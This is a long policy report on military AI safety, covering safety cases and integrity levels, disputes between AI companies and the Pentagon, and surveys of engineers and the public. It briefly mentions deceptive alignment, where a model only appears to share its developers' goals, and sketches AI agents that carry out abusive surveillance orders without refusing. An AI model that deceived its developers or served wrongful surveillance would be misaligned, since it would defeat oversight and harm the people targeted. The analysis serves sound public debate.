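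Engineers turn such a limit into a target for each safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automatic anti-aircraft gun locks on to a friendly aircraft once a year, and that the government will accept one shootdown per gun every 5,000 years. An army with 100 of these guns would then expect one shootdown every 50 years. The safeguard that blocks the shot must fail in no more than one of every 5,000 such lock-ons, or 0.02 percent. That target falls in level 3 of the four safety integrity levels engineers use for such targets.

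| Safety integrity level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 percent | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 percent | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 percent | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 percent | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The builder must then show that the safeguard meets the target. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about 15,000 lock-ons without a failure, so engineers also argue from the design. They trace how each fault could lead to a wrong shot and what would stop it. They set out the argument and its evidence in a safety case, which covers one use in one environment. Some risk always remains, and British practice is to reduce it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A named person then accepts what is left.

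The Pentagon has its own version, the standard MIL-STD-882E. A representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree before anyone accepts a risk in the two highest categories, according to AcqNotes' defence purchasing guide, *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. The standard also requires engineers to assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons. So the critics are asking the Pentagon to apply rules it already has.

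Khlaaf and Myers West argue that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, fall short at nearly every stage. No legislature has decided how much risk from military AI is acceptable, so companies decide for themselves. Developers also test their models in general, whereas aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. A good score on puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model will select targets. Even a system built for one job can fail when conditions change. Toh and Ayoub describe a target recognition system that detected missile threats correctly only 25 percent of the time in a 2021 Air Force test, because the footage came from a different angle than its training data.

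The companies' safety cases draw particular criticism. In some, the company promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind used a safety case to produce a target, although the target is supposed to come first. Developers also rely on red-teaming, in which they adjust the model after testers try to provoke harmful outputs. This finds faults but does not show how often the remaining ones will appear.

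The complaint that safety thresholds lack numbers still holds. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), companies' thresholds are largely qualitative or based on what a model can do, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. To help fill this gap, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common limits for cyber and biological misuse based on the harm a model could be expected to cause. This is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want, except that no elected body has chosen the limits.

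Khlaaf and Myers West also wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is no longer true of the best models. But a model that solves new problems can still fail unpredictably at routine ones, and anyone preparing a safety case needs to know how often.

In a 2026 statement, Khlaaf went further and argued that language models are too unreliable even to recommend targets to a human, because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions. On this view, a developer who admits that its model is unfit for autonomous weapons has conceded that it is also unfit for decision support. That doesn't quite follow, because the risk also depends on how many errors the human catches. Catching nine out of ten would cut the risk tenfold, which is worthwhile but would only just reach level 1 in the table, while a hurried human who approved nearly everything would barely reduce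 it.

The most useful reply is *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety engineers at the University of York. They agree that AI developers' safety cases differ greatly from established practice. Once a model is finished, developers tend to argue that they have looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. In aerospace, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it passed its flight tests.

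However, Feakins and colleagues think AI developers can adopt much of the older approach. Their sketch of a safety case draws on evidence from training, release and later monitoring, and treats deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals, as one hazard among others. They expect many quantitative techniques to work poorly on neural networks, but point out that safety engineers also accept well-supported qualitative arguments.

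Treating misalignment as an ordinary hazard seems better than dismissing it. Khlaaf and Myers West largely dismiss worries about it as speculative, which was easier to do before the incidents of summer 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, so the Pentagon probably needs some new methods as well as established hazard management.

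Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Starr, who thought that military organisations, like autocracies, give too much weight to protecting the regime and too little to protecting the individual. That view is in tension with one of their main recommendations, which is to preserve the military's existing standards and thresholds. They fear that if those standards fall, the lower ones will spread to policing and energy, because civilian and military engineers borrow from each other. That would reverse the benefit that optimists expect military demand to bring civilians.

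They object to current practice. An earlier post, AI Now Institute's *Safety and War*, called for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there was enough evidence of safety, so it did not rule them out permanently. But a moratorium that lasted until someone could produce a conventional safety case for a language model might last a long time.

### Reliable weapons and wrongful orders

Better engineering does not address the objection that military AI can be misused. A drone that always hits the person its operator selects is safer for bystanders than one that misses, but no safer for someone the operator had no right to kill.

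Alignment researchers argued about whether military demand makes AI less safe in 2026, after AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, its small DARPA-funded project, on an online forum where many of them post. One strongly anti-war reader objected that the advert did not belong in a place devoted to AI safety, just as an oil company should not recruit at an environmental conference for help with cleaner drilling, however useful the expertise would be. The reader considered armed forces the worst possible actors when it comes to misuse, because they build systems that are dangerous by design. The reader also considered recent US military action in Iran and Venezuela illegal, and wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, including a commitment to peace.

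The project's defenders answered that objecting to this kind of basic science would rule out all basic research on alignment. They also made the usual argument against a boycott, that the Pentagon would build AI anyway and build it worse. They accused researchers who stayed away of caring more about their own moral purity than about results, and dismissed the call for AI with moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal.

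This reply is strong on misalignment but hardly touches misuse. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a system carries out an order correctly with probability *f*, and that a share *q* of its orders are wrongful. Carrying out a wrongful order does harm *W*, and a malfunction does harm *M* on average. The expected harm per order is:

*f* × *q* × *W* + (1 − *f*) × *M*

Raising *f* reduces harm only if *M* is greater than *q* × *W*. If a malfunction does 100 units of harm and a wrongful order does 400, greater reliability reduces harm as long as fewer than a quarter of orders are wrongful. The model leaves out the good that rightful orders do, which favours reliability. It also leaves out that a force is likely to give more orders to a system it trusts.

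The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the government giving the orders. People who think the United States usually fights for good reasons should want its AI to work, while those who think it often doesn't may reasonably refuse to help. For them, misuse counts against the US military having any role in AI, however well it tests its systems.

The objector's proposal, AI that refuses unlawful orders, would be a partial answer. Companies already train commercial models to decline some requests, but Khlaaf and Myers West cite repeated findings that such safeguards are brittle. Armed forces also may not want a system that might refuse a commander's orders.

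AICRAFT's pilots amount to roughly nine weeks of work for one engineer, which is too little to justify much hope or alarm. AICRAFT's organisers hope it will lead to much larger government investment. Vaiana has since announced another government-funded round at AE Studio. It is again for six researchers, but this time they must each address one of six questions that the company has set. The people who shared *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on the forum welcomed DARPA's much larger programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into military systems, the outcome the objector feared.

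### Secrecy and the suppliers' influence

Even a well-intentioned government can make bad decisions if it depends on people who profit from them. Toh and Ayoub examined this risk by tracking Pentagon payments to AI companies. Palantir's annual defence revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in fiscal year 2025. That of Anduril, which makes drones and the software that runs them, grew from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million. Among the 100 contractors with the largest defence revenues, Anduril had the fastest typical growth over the past decade and Palantir the fifth fastest.

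Palantir and Anduril are still small beside the traditional contractors. Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion in 2025, more than 80 times as much as either. It also spent more on lobbying, at $11.7 million against Palantir's $4.4 million and Anduril's $1.7 million. But relative to defence revenue, Palantir spent about 30 times as much as Lockheed, although some of that lobbying presumably served its non-defence business.

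Toh and Ayoub are more concerned about influence that lobbying figures don't capture. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025 and oversees what it buys. The Army also commissioned four technology executives, including Palantir's chief technology officer and one from OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI strategy. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until 2024.

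Obadal has promised to stay out of most matters that affect Anduril's finances and to give up his remaining stock, and the Army says the four executives will play no part in its contracts. They could still help their companies by persuading the Army to use more AI in general. But people from industry do not always push for speed. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired a national commission on AI, and Congress wrote dozens of its recommendations into law. Scharre praises the commission for devoting a chapter to the risks of autonomous weapons and AI in war, and for urging better testing.

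The most direct threat to safety comes when a supplier helps design the tests. The Pentagon relied on Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to develop a framework for testing such models for military use. Industry leaders have also urged it to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this with the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to let Boeing oversee parts of its own safety inspections, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Suppliers understand their products best, so some involvement is unavoidable. But the Pentagon needs enough staff of its own to disagree with them, and its operational test office, which has shrunk, oversees 268 weapons systems.

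Secrecy makes the safety of military AI harder to check. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has called military AI a "double black box", because an AI system that nobody can fully explain operates inside a national security system that outsiders cannot see into. Toh and Ayoub add a third box, the supplier's trade secrets. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, found in a 2022 review that contractors often left basic details of their algorithms out of the forms meant to show that they followed its ethical guidelines. About half of the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements go to groups of companies, and the public often cannot tell which company in a group gets the money.

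A US Army memo from September 2025 reported "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system developed by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users saw or did on the system, which left it vulnerable to insiders and hackers. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately. Oversight had not failed completely, since the Army's own staff found the problems, but they found them after the Army had agreed to buy the system.

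Toh and Ayoub want stronger oversight of military AI rather than an end to it. They recommend a larger test office, public summaries of high-risk systems, contracts that give the Pentagon the data it needs for audits, and technical experts who work for Congress. They think these steps would increase trust and so encourage adoption. Better contracts and firmer rules could reduce suppliers' secrecy and conflicts of interest.

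Military secrecy is a harder problem. An army has a sound reason to hide the conditions in which its target recognition fails, because an enemy who knew them would recreate them. The same information would help other developers avoid the fault and help the public judge whether the system should be used. Officials could share more of it with Congress and experts who have security clearance, but any armed force that uses AI, however well run, will have to keep some failures secret.

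## Who should set the limits: governments, companies or engineers

Armed forces will keep some AI failures secret, so most citizens cannot judge whether a military system is fit to use, and somebody has to judge for them. Governments get their authority from elections, but companies and their engineers know more about what a model can do. Some safety-minded engineers accept military work because they hope to influence how armed forces use the technology.

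### Leaving it to the law

People who want governments to decide usually argue from civilian control of the armed forces. Voters can remove the politicians who order a war, and courts can punish commanders who fight it unlawfully, but nobody elected the managers of an AI company. If those managers can forbid a lawful operation, they are making part of their country's defence policy. Commanders also need to know in advance what their software will do, which is hard if each supplier forbids different uses. According to Fortune (2026), Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said he wanted several AI suppliers on "the same exact terms" so that the Pentagon would not depend on any one of them.

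The law already covers a good deal. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a Pentagon lawyer, lists the main rules. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they had reason to know of them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent them. International law forbids indiscriminate attacks on civilians. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, and Pentagon policy requires systems designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Bowne concedes that applying these rules to AI is fairly new and perhaps untested.

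The law also has gaps, most obviously on surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant before the government searches someone's private records. But companies collect and sell people's location histories and browsing records, and government agencies can often buy them without a warrant. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal view by OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, describes this as a way to "launder" surveillance. People used to have some protection because no agency had enough analysts to read all the data, but AI removes that protection. Barak cites research by Lermen and colleagues in which language models identified people from supposedly anonymous data on a large scale.

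An any-lawful-use clause may permit uses of AI that most Americans think are already illegal. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reports a February poll in which 70 percent agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. The law is much less clear than that when the government has bought the data.

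Barak also worries about who will enforce the law. Governments that spied on their own citizens have needed many people to help. In East Germany, one percent of the population informed for the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. Any of those people could in principle have refused an order or leaked it, but AI agents might do the same work without ever refusing or leaking. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each audit might look lawful to the agent that carries it out, because an agent that sees one file at a time cannot tell that all the files belong to the opposition.

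Defenders of government authority can rightly reply that these are reasons to pass better laws, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute. But Congress legislates slowly, and in the meantime a contract that allows every lawful use lets the government use AI in ways that are legal only because legislators have not yet considered them. Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center considered even the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate, and warned that the Trump administration might weaken them further.

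### Refusal by the company

When AI companies refuse uses for which their models are unfit, their argument is about the product and doesn't depend on an opinion of the customer's aims. A tyre maker can likewise warn that its tyres are unsafe above a certain speed without having an opinion about where the driver is going. AI companies usually know better than their customers how often a model invents facts, and they will get some of the blame if it does so in a war.

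In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic held to two conditions. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* summarises them as no use in fully autonomous weapons and no mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The tyre maker's argument supports the condition on weapons. Barak, who works for a competitor of Anthropic, agrees that a general-purpose frontier model is "an extremely poor fit" for directing a weapon. Autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they can keep going when the enemy jams their radio link, but a jammed drone can't reach a model on a distant server.

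The same argument does not support the condition on surveillance. A language model might be extremely good at going through people's records, which is why using one for surveillance is frightening. A company that refuses this work is judging what its government ought to do.

Critics say no company has a public mandate for such judgements. A company can also change its rules without asking anyone, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it dropped its ban on military uses. Defenders answer that declining to sell something is not governing, because the government can still buy from a competitor, build its own model or ask Congress for a law. This argument is convincing when there are several good suppliers but less so when there is only one. Michael acknowledged in March 2026 that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Pentagon because its competitors had been less aggressive about sending engineers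 to work alongside users.

A company's refusal tends to have the least effect when it is easiest to justify. If five companies can do the work, any of them is clearly free to refuse, but one of the other four will probably take it on. As a hypothetical example, suppose a campaign would lead to 10 wrongful deaths with a careful supplier's model, 14 with a careless rival's model and 6 if planned without AI. The careful supplier's refusal would then reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the rival stepping in were below one half. If planning without AI would instead lead to 12 deaths, because tired staff make more mistakes, refusal would increase deaths whether or not the rival stepped in.

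These numbers don't account for publicity. Barak notes that Anthropic's earlier defence contract attracted little attention, and hopes that the dispute will raise standards across the industry. According to Barak, OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon ruled out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data. So a replacement is not always much less careful, at least when the public is paying attention.

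### Engineers who withhold their work

Engineers can resign over military AI without having a mandate to set limits on it. Some people argue that engineers who knowingly help to build a tool for killing share responsibility with whoever uses it. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) recounts that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, opposed military uses "very firmly" and worried that military organisations "put duty before morality". Others object only to particular uses. Fortune reports that a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI resigned in March 2026 over the same concerns that Anthropic had raised, but said that AI has an important role in national security.

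Responsibility can also be a reason to do defence work. Alexander Karp, who runs Palantir, argued in 2020 that people who ask others to put themselves in harm's way have a duty to give them what they need. An engineer whose refusal leaves soldiers with worse equipment is partly responsible for that. How much this should count depends on whether the soldiers ought to be fighting, the question that divided alignment researchers over AICRAFT.

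General-purpose models make it harder for engineers to withhold their work from the military. An engineer who objected to Project Maven could ask to work on something else. But an improvement in a language model's reasoning helps both students and targeting officers, so an engineer can withhold it only by leaving the company, which keeps any finished work. Engineers also may not know whom they are working for. Only 17 percent of the AI professionals whom Aiken and colleagues surveyed always knew who funded their projects. The option to withhold work is therefore most useful to the few engineers who adapt a model for military users.

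An employer can easily replace one engineer but not several hundred. But a group large enough to force its employer to drop a contract has the same unelected power that critics object to in companies. Its members may also be less committed than they seem. Several Google employees resigned over Project Maven, compared with the thousands who signed the 2018 letter against it.

### Taking part to gain influence

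Microsoft bid for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract in 2018, although some of its employees objected. According to Aiken and colleagues, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company bid because it wanted to support the people who defend the United States and to take part in the debate about how to use new technology responsibly.

Barak makes a more reluctant case, preferring that AI companies work on science, health care and education before anything to do with weapons or spying, and that someone else's company do the military work. But now that OpenAI has signed a deal, Barak wants its safety staff to make the most of it. The company plans to start with the least risky uses, run its own safety filters and place its own engineers alongside military users. It will not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now. Barak thinks the contract's wording matters less than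 how well these safeguards work, and wants AI companies to measure and report the risk of mass surveillance as they do the risk of biological weapons.

The obvious difficulty is secrecy. Barak accepts that abuse is much harder to detect in classified work, and notes that the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden's leaks. An engineer who finds something wrong on a classified network cannot discuss it with a newspaper or with colleagues who lack a security clearance. The remaining options are to report it through official channels, such as an inspector general or a committee of Congress, or to persuade the company to withdraw.

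Insiders are more likely to notice abuses that involve many requests than those that involve few. Barak argues that a safety filter need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because of the scale of such surveillance. A filter that independently caught only 1 percent of improper requests would have a better than 99.9 percent chance of catching at least one of a thousand such requests. But a wrongful air strike might involve a single request, which the same filter would miss 99 times out of 100.

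Engagement works best for companies that are still prepared to refuse military work. If the Pentagon knows that a supplier will never leave, it can ignore the supplier's safety team. Leaving becomes harder as a company comes to rely on military revenue.

### A lawful request to rank targets

Suppose an officer has files on 200 suspected enemy sites and asks a general-purpose language model to rank them for air strikes. The war is lawful, a military lawyer reviews every strike, and a commander approves it. The staff have time to examine only 20 files properly before the next aircraft take off.

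Suppose also that 10 of the 200 files are mistaken and describe civilian buildings. If the ranking were unrelated to the mistakes, the top 20 would contain one mistaken file on average. If the model ranks files with vivid, confident detail higher, and the mistaken files happen to have more of it, the top 20 might contain three or four. The commander still makes every decision, but the model's ranking determines which files anyone reads.

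Those who leave the matter to the law would let the officer go ahead and hold the commander responsible for the result. But the law sets no limit on how often such a ranking may be wrong, and the Pentagon's AI testing manual, as issued in 2024, does not cover language models. Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) he expects that as AI takes over tasks such as choosing targets, people will be unable to supervise everything it does and will have to trust it. He argues that armed forces need rules for this because they want their weapons to work as intended, whether or not autonomy is unethical in itself. A government that accepted this argument would decide before the first strike how many errors to allow.

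Neither of Anthropic's conditions covers the request, since a human approves each strike and the targets are abroad. A company could still refuse by arguing that its model is unfit to rank targets, as Khlaaf thinks all language models are. To support that claim properly, the company would need to know how the model performs on military files, most of which it may not see. It might do better to agree on condition that the armed force tests the model first and shares the results.

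An engineer who helped train the model may never hear about the request. The engineer who connects the model to the target files knows what it is for and bears much more of the responsibility. That engineer can refuse, though a colleague could probably finish the job within days.

Barak calls helping people to select targets "a very heavy burden" and thinks OpenAI should not expand into it without very extensive testing. An engineer on the project could do some of that testing, for example by adding files on known schools and hospitals to the list of possible targets and counting how many reached the top 20. If the results were bad and the officer used the ranking anyway, the engineer could only report it or resign.

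People with all four views could agree to test the model, but they would disagree about who may stop the officer if it hasn't been tested or did badly. The government has by far the best claim to decide which lawful strikes to carry out. But being elected does not give a government the knowledge to judge whether a ranking is any good, and on that question a supplier's warning should count for more than an officer's confidence.

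### What engineers and executives told researchers

Four studies asked people in the AI industry what they thought of military work, but the answers are now dated. Researchers collected those for three of the studies between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and Bowne had written about some of the interviews for the fourth by February 2021.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailed people with AI skills who worked for AI companies in six US cities. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defence contractors, and graduates of leading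 computer science departments. The fieldwork dates come from ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, and the response rate comes from a later CSET comparison. Bowne surveyed executives and managers at companies whose AI products might have military uses, and interviewed 15 of them.

| Study | Fieldwork | Who answered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September to October 2019 | 524 machine learning researchers | 17 percent |
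| Aiken and colleagues | March to May 2020 | 160 AI professionals | 4 percent |
| RAND | December 2020 to April 2021 | 1,178 software engineers and other technical staff | 1.1 percent |
| Bowne | Under way by February 2021 | Executives and managers at 111 companies | 30 percent of the 370 companies invited |

Few of the technical staff rejected military work altogether. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The purpose of the work mattered more. Among the machine learning researchers, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20 percent on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent on military logistics.

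Aiken and colleagues tested this with an experiment in which each respondent read one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. The contract was for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, for augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, or for office administration. The weather and headset contracts each came in a US version and a version with allies. Of the people who read about the US weather project, 86 percent (18 of 21) were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent (8 of 19) for the US headset project. With so few respondents, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Adding allies made no significant difference.

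iHLS's *AI for Military Uses* explains that RAND's scenarios varied in how close the AI was to the fighting, how destructive it was and how closely people supervised it. About a third of the staff at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. According to CSET, 71 percent of all respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Many were also concerned about AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a human. This was the closest any of the studies came to the ranking of targets.

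Many respondents said they would act on their objections. Of the machine learning researchers, 31 percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. In Aiken and colleagues' experiment, the most common response to a battlefield project was to avoid working on it, and very few people considered resigning or protesting in public. The headsets were a milder test than autonomous weapons, which probably explains much of the difference, and people can also threaten to resign in a survey without risking their jobs.

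Aiken and colleagues asked 62 professionals who should be responsible for reducing the harm from new AI technologies. Nearly all named national governments, and 91 percent named companies. They ranked governments as the most responsible and individual researchers as the least, so most did not think that people like themselves should carry the main responsibility.

Only a minority of them, though, trusted the US government or military to develop AI in the public interest, while more than three quarters trusted their own employer. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73 on a trust scale from 0 to 3, less than half the 1.56 the American public gave it in 2018.

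Executives in Bowne's survey were more comfortable, with 76 percent agreeing at least somewhat that their company trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically. About 65 percent were comfortable with lethal uses of their own product, and 11 percent were not. In the interviews, no executive called ethics an absolute deal-breaker, though several at start-ups would not have supplied technology for lethal use even under human control. One at a large company said it would happily sell the Pentagon general AI services, which the executive compared to cars, but probably not specifically military products, which were more like tanks. The interviewees worried much more about losing control of their intellectual property than about ethics.

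Bowne's respondents had some reason to be polite, because Bowne worked for the Pentagon and told them so, and about 77 percent of the companies had already carried out a Pentagon contract. The sample was not random, and Bowne warns against generalising from it. The Pentagon also paid for RAND's study, according to its data safeguarding plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*. The funding does not make the answers wrong. RAND's study also had a low response rate, which implies that more than 100,000 people received an invitation and nearly 99 percent of them did not respond.

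To check whether the subject put people off, Aiken and colleagues removed references to defence and national security from some invitations. The response rate hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, but they still could not rule out that respondents and non-respondents felt differently about the Pentagon. Zhang and colleagues had the best response rate of the three surveys of technical staff, although academics were more likely to answer than industry researchers. The employee letters of 2026 are more recent, but they show only the opinions of people who chose to sign.

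### What the public thinks

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). They asked how appropriate it was for armed forces to use AI in six ways. Three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

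People preferred non-lethal uses, and their support fell as AI took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries surveyed. But people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were only a little less supportive of the other uses. The best predictor of support for military AI was believing that AI generally benefits society, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive". That suggests many people would accept AI that helps choose targets as long as a human decides, though the survey left out countries at war, such as Ukraine and Israel.

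In two American polls, most adults wanted a human to stay in charge of lethal force. In ITIF's poll of 1,976 adults, 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned in March, 75 percent of 2,200 adults agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. However, 29 percent also said yes when asked whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life. Since these two figures add up to 104 percent, at least 4 percent must have agreed with both, so some of the answers probably reflect the wording more than a settled opinion.

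Opinion is more divided on whether a company may refuse. In ITIF's poll, 67 percent said that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. When asked explicitly about the trade-off, 53 percent would let AI companies restrict military uses and 29 percent would require them to give the military full access. Support for companies' right to set restrictions was 43 percent among Republicans and 58 percent among Democrats. When Change Research asked voters a similar question, 42 percent favoured letting the company decide.

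Voters seem more willing to support an AI company's refusal on surveillance, where it cannot claim that its product is unfit, than on military operations. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,251 likely voters. In it, 53 percent thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations, and 66 percent said the same about analysing citizens' personal data. Demand Progress campaigns against warrantless surveillance, so it had an interest in the result.

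None of this gives companies a mandate to set the rules. In ITIF's poll in late February, 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. When asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics review board, the most popular choice, while 14 percent chose AI companies and 14 percent the military. A quarter did not know.

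## Whether the Pentagon's AI safety commitments have lasted

Leaving the limits on military AI to governments means trusting them to keep the limits they set for themselves. Since 2012, the Pentagon has set itself limits through a directive on autonomous weapons, five ethical principles, and guidance on applying those principles. A defence secretary can change all of these with a memorandum, and Hegseth has begun to do so. Independent testing is harder to undo because Congress requires it by statute.

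### The directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that it was meant to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The directive listed many possible causes, including coding errors, enemy cyber attacks and problems in how operators interact with their machines.

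Under the directive, three senior officials could approve an autonomous weapon by certifying twice that it met the directive's criteria, once before its development received funding and again before the armed forces fielded it. The Pentagon could waive certification if the military need was urgent, and weapons that the directive classed as semi-autonomous did not need it. Many people nevertheless mistook the directive for a ban. Wired, in a headline cited by Gubrud (2015), promised that a human would always decide when a robot kills. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy and that the directive exempts cyber weapons.

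The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This vague wording is useful because it can cover very different situations. A sailor who switches on an automatic gun because missiles are approaching has probably exercised enough judgment, while someone who sends a drone to hunt for vehicles over a town for six hours may not have. But the wording also lets an official call almost anything appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon kept it when revising the directive, without clarifying it.

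The Department of Defense issued that revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. A former official whose office rewrote the directive explained the reasons in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. Campaigners seemed to think that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it believed that the rules prohibited autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine had also shown how useful such weapons are when jamming disrupts remotely piloted ones. The new text was 24 pages long, up from 15, and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, it imposed no major new limits on development.

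The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the current review, which is additional to the ordinary review for new weapons. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

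According to a 2023 summary on the Department of War website, a weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions to pass. If it cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander set, it must stop the attack or get input from its operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that if machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

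The review's effect is hard to judge. Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the directive, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full review process in the decade before the revision. Perhaps nobody had wanted to build a weapon that required it, or designers had kept within the exemptions. Horowitz still thought the policy had succeeded by committing the Pentagon to human judgment.

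Reporters then spent months asking the Pentagon whether any weapon had gone through the revised review process but learned little, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming". It is therefore unclear whether the review has stopped any dangerous weapons.

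### Five principles and a voluntary toolkit

The directive covers only weapons. For AI in general, the Defense Innovation Board proposed five ethical principles in October 2019, after a year of work that included two public listening sessions, three meetings with experts and two practical exercises with Pentagon staff. According to its *AI Principles*, the board wanted international norms for military AI to reflect democratic values, and troops and the public to trust the technology. It also hoped to repair the Pentagon's ties with universities and technology companies, which had weakened over 30 years.

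| Principle | What the board proposed | Illustration: software that finds military vehicles in drone video |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for outcomes | A named officer answers for a strike that relied on it |
| Equitable | Staff take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that harms people | Developers check whether it mistakes one region's delivery vans for army trucks |
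| Traceable | Technical experts understand the system and can audit its data and design | Investigators can find out which footage trained it |
| Reliable | Staff define what the system is for and test it for that use throughout its life | Nobody uses it over snow until testers have tried it there |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or software can shut it down | An operator can switch it off if it starts flagging ambulances |

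The Pentagon adopted five AI ethics principles in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, which proposed them, had described them as guides to action and accepted that one might override another in a particular case. The principles don't make any specific person or office responsible for refusing a system that falls short of them.

Reliability is probably the hardest of the five principles for a language model to meet, because the board wanted each system to have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use". The Pentagon now offers commercial models to three million people, who use them for many kinds of work. Testers can hardly check whether a model is reliable for its intended use if nobody has defined that use.

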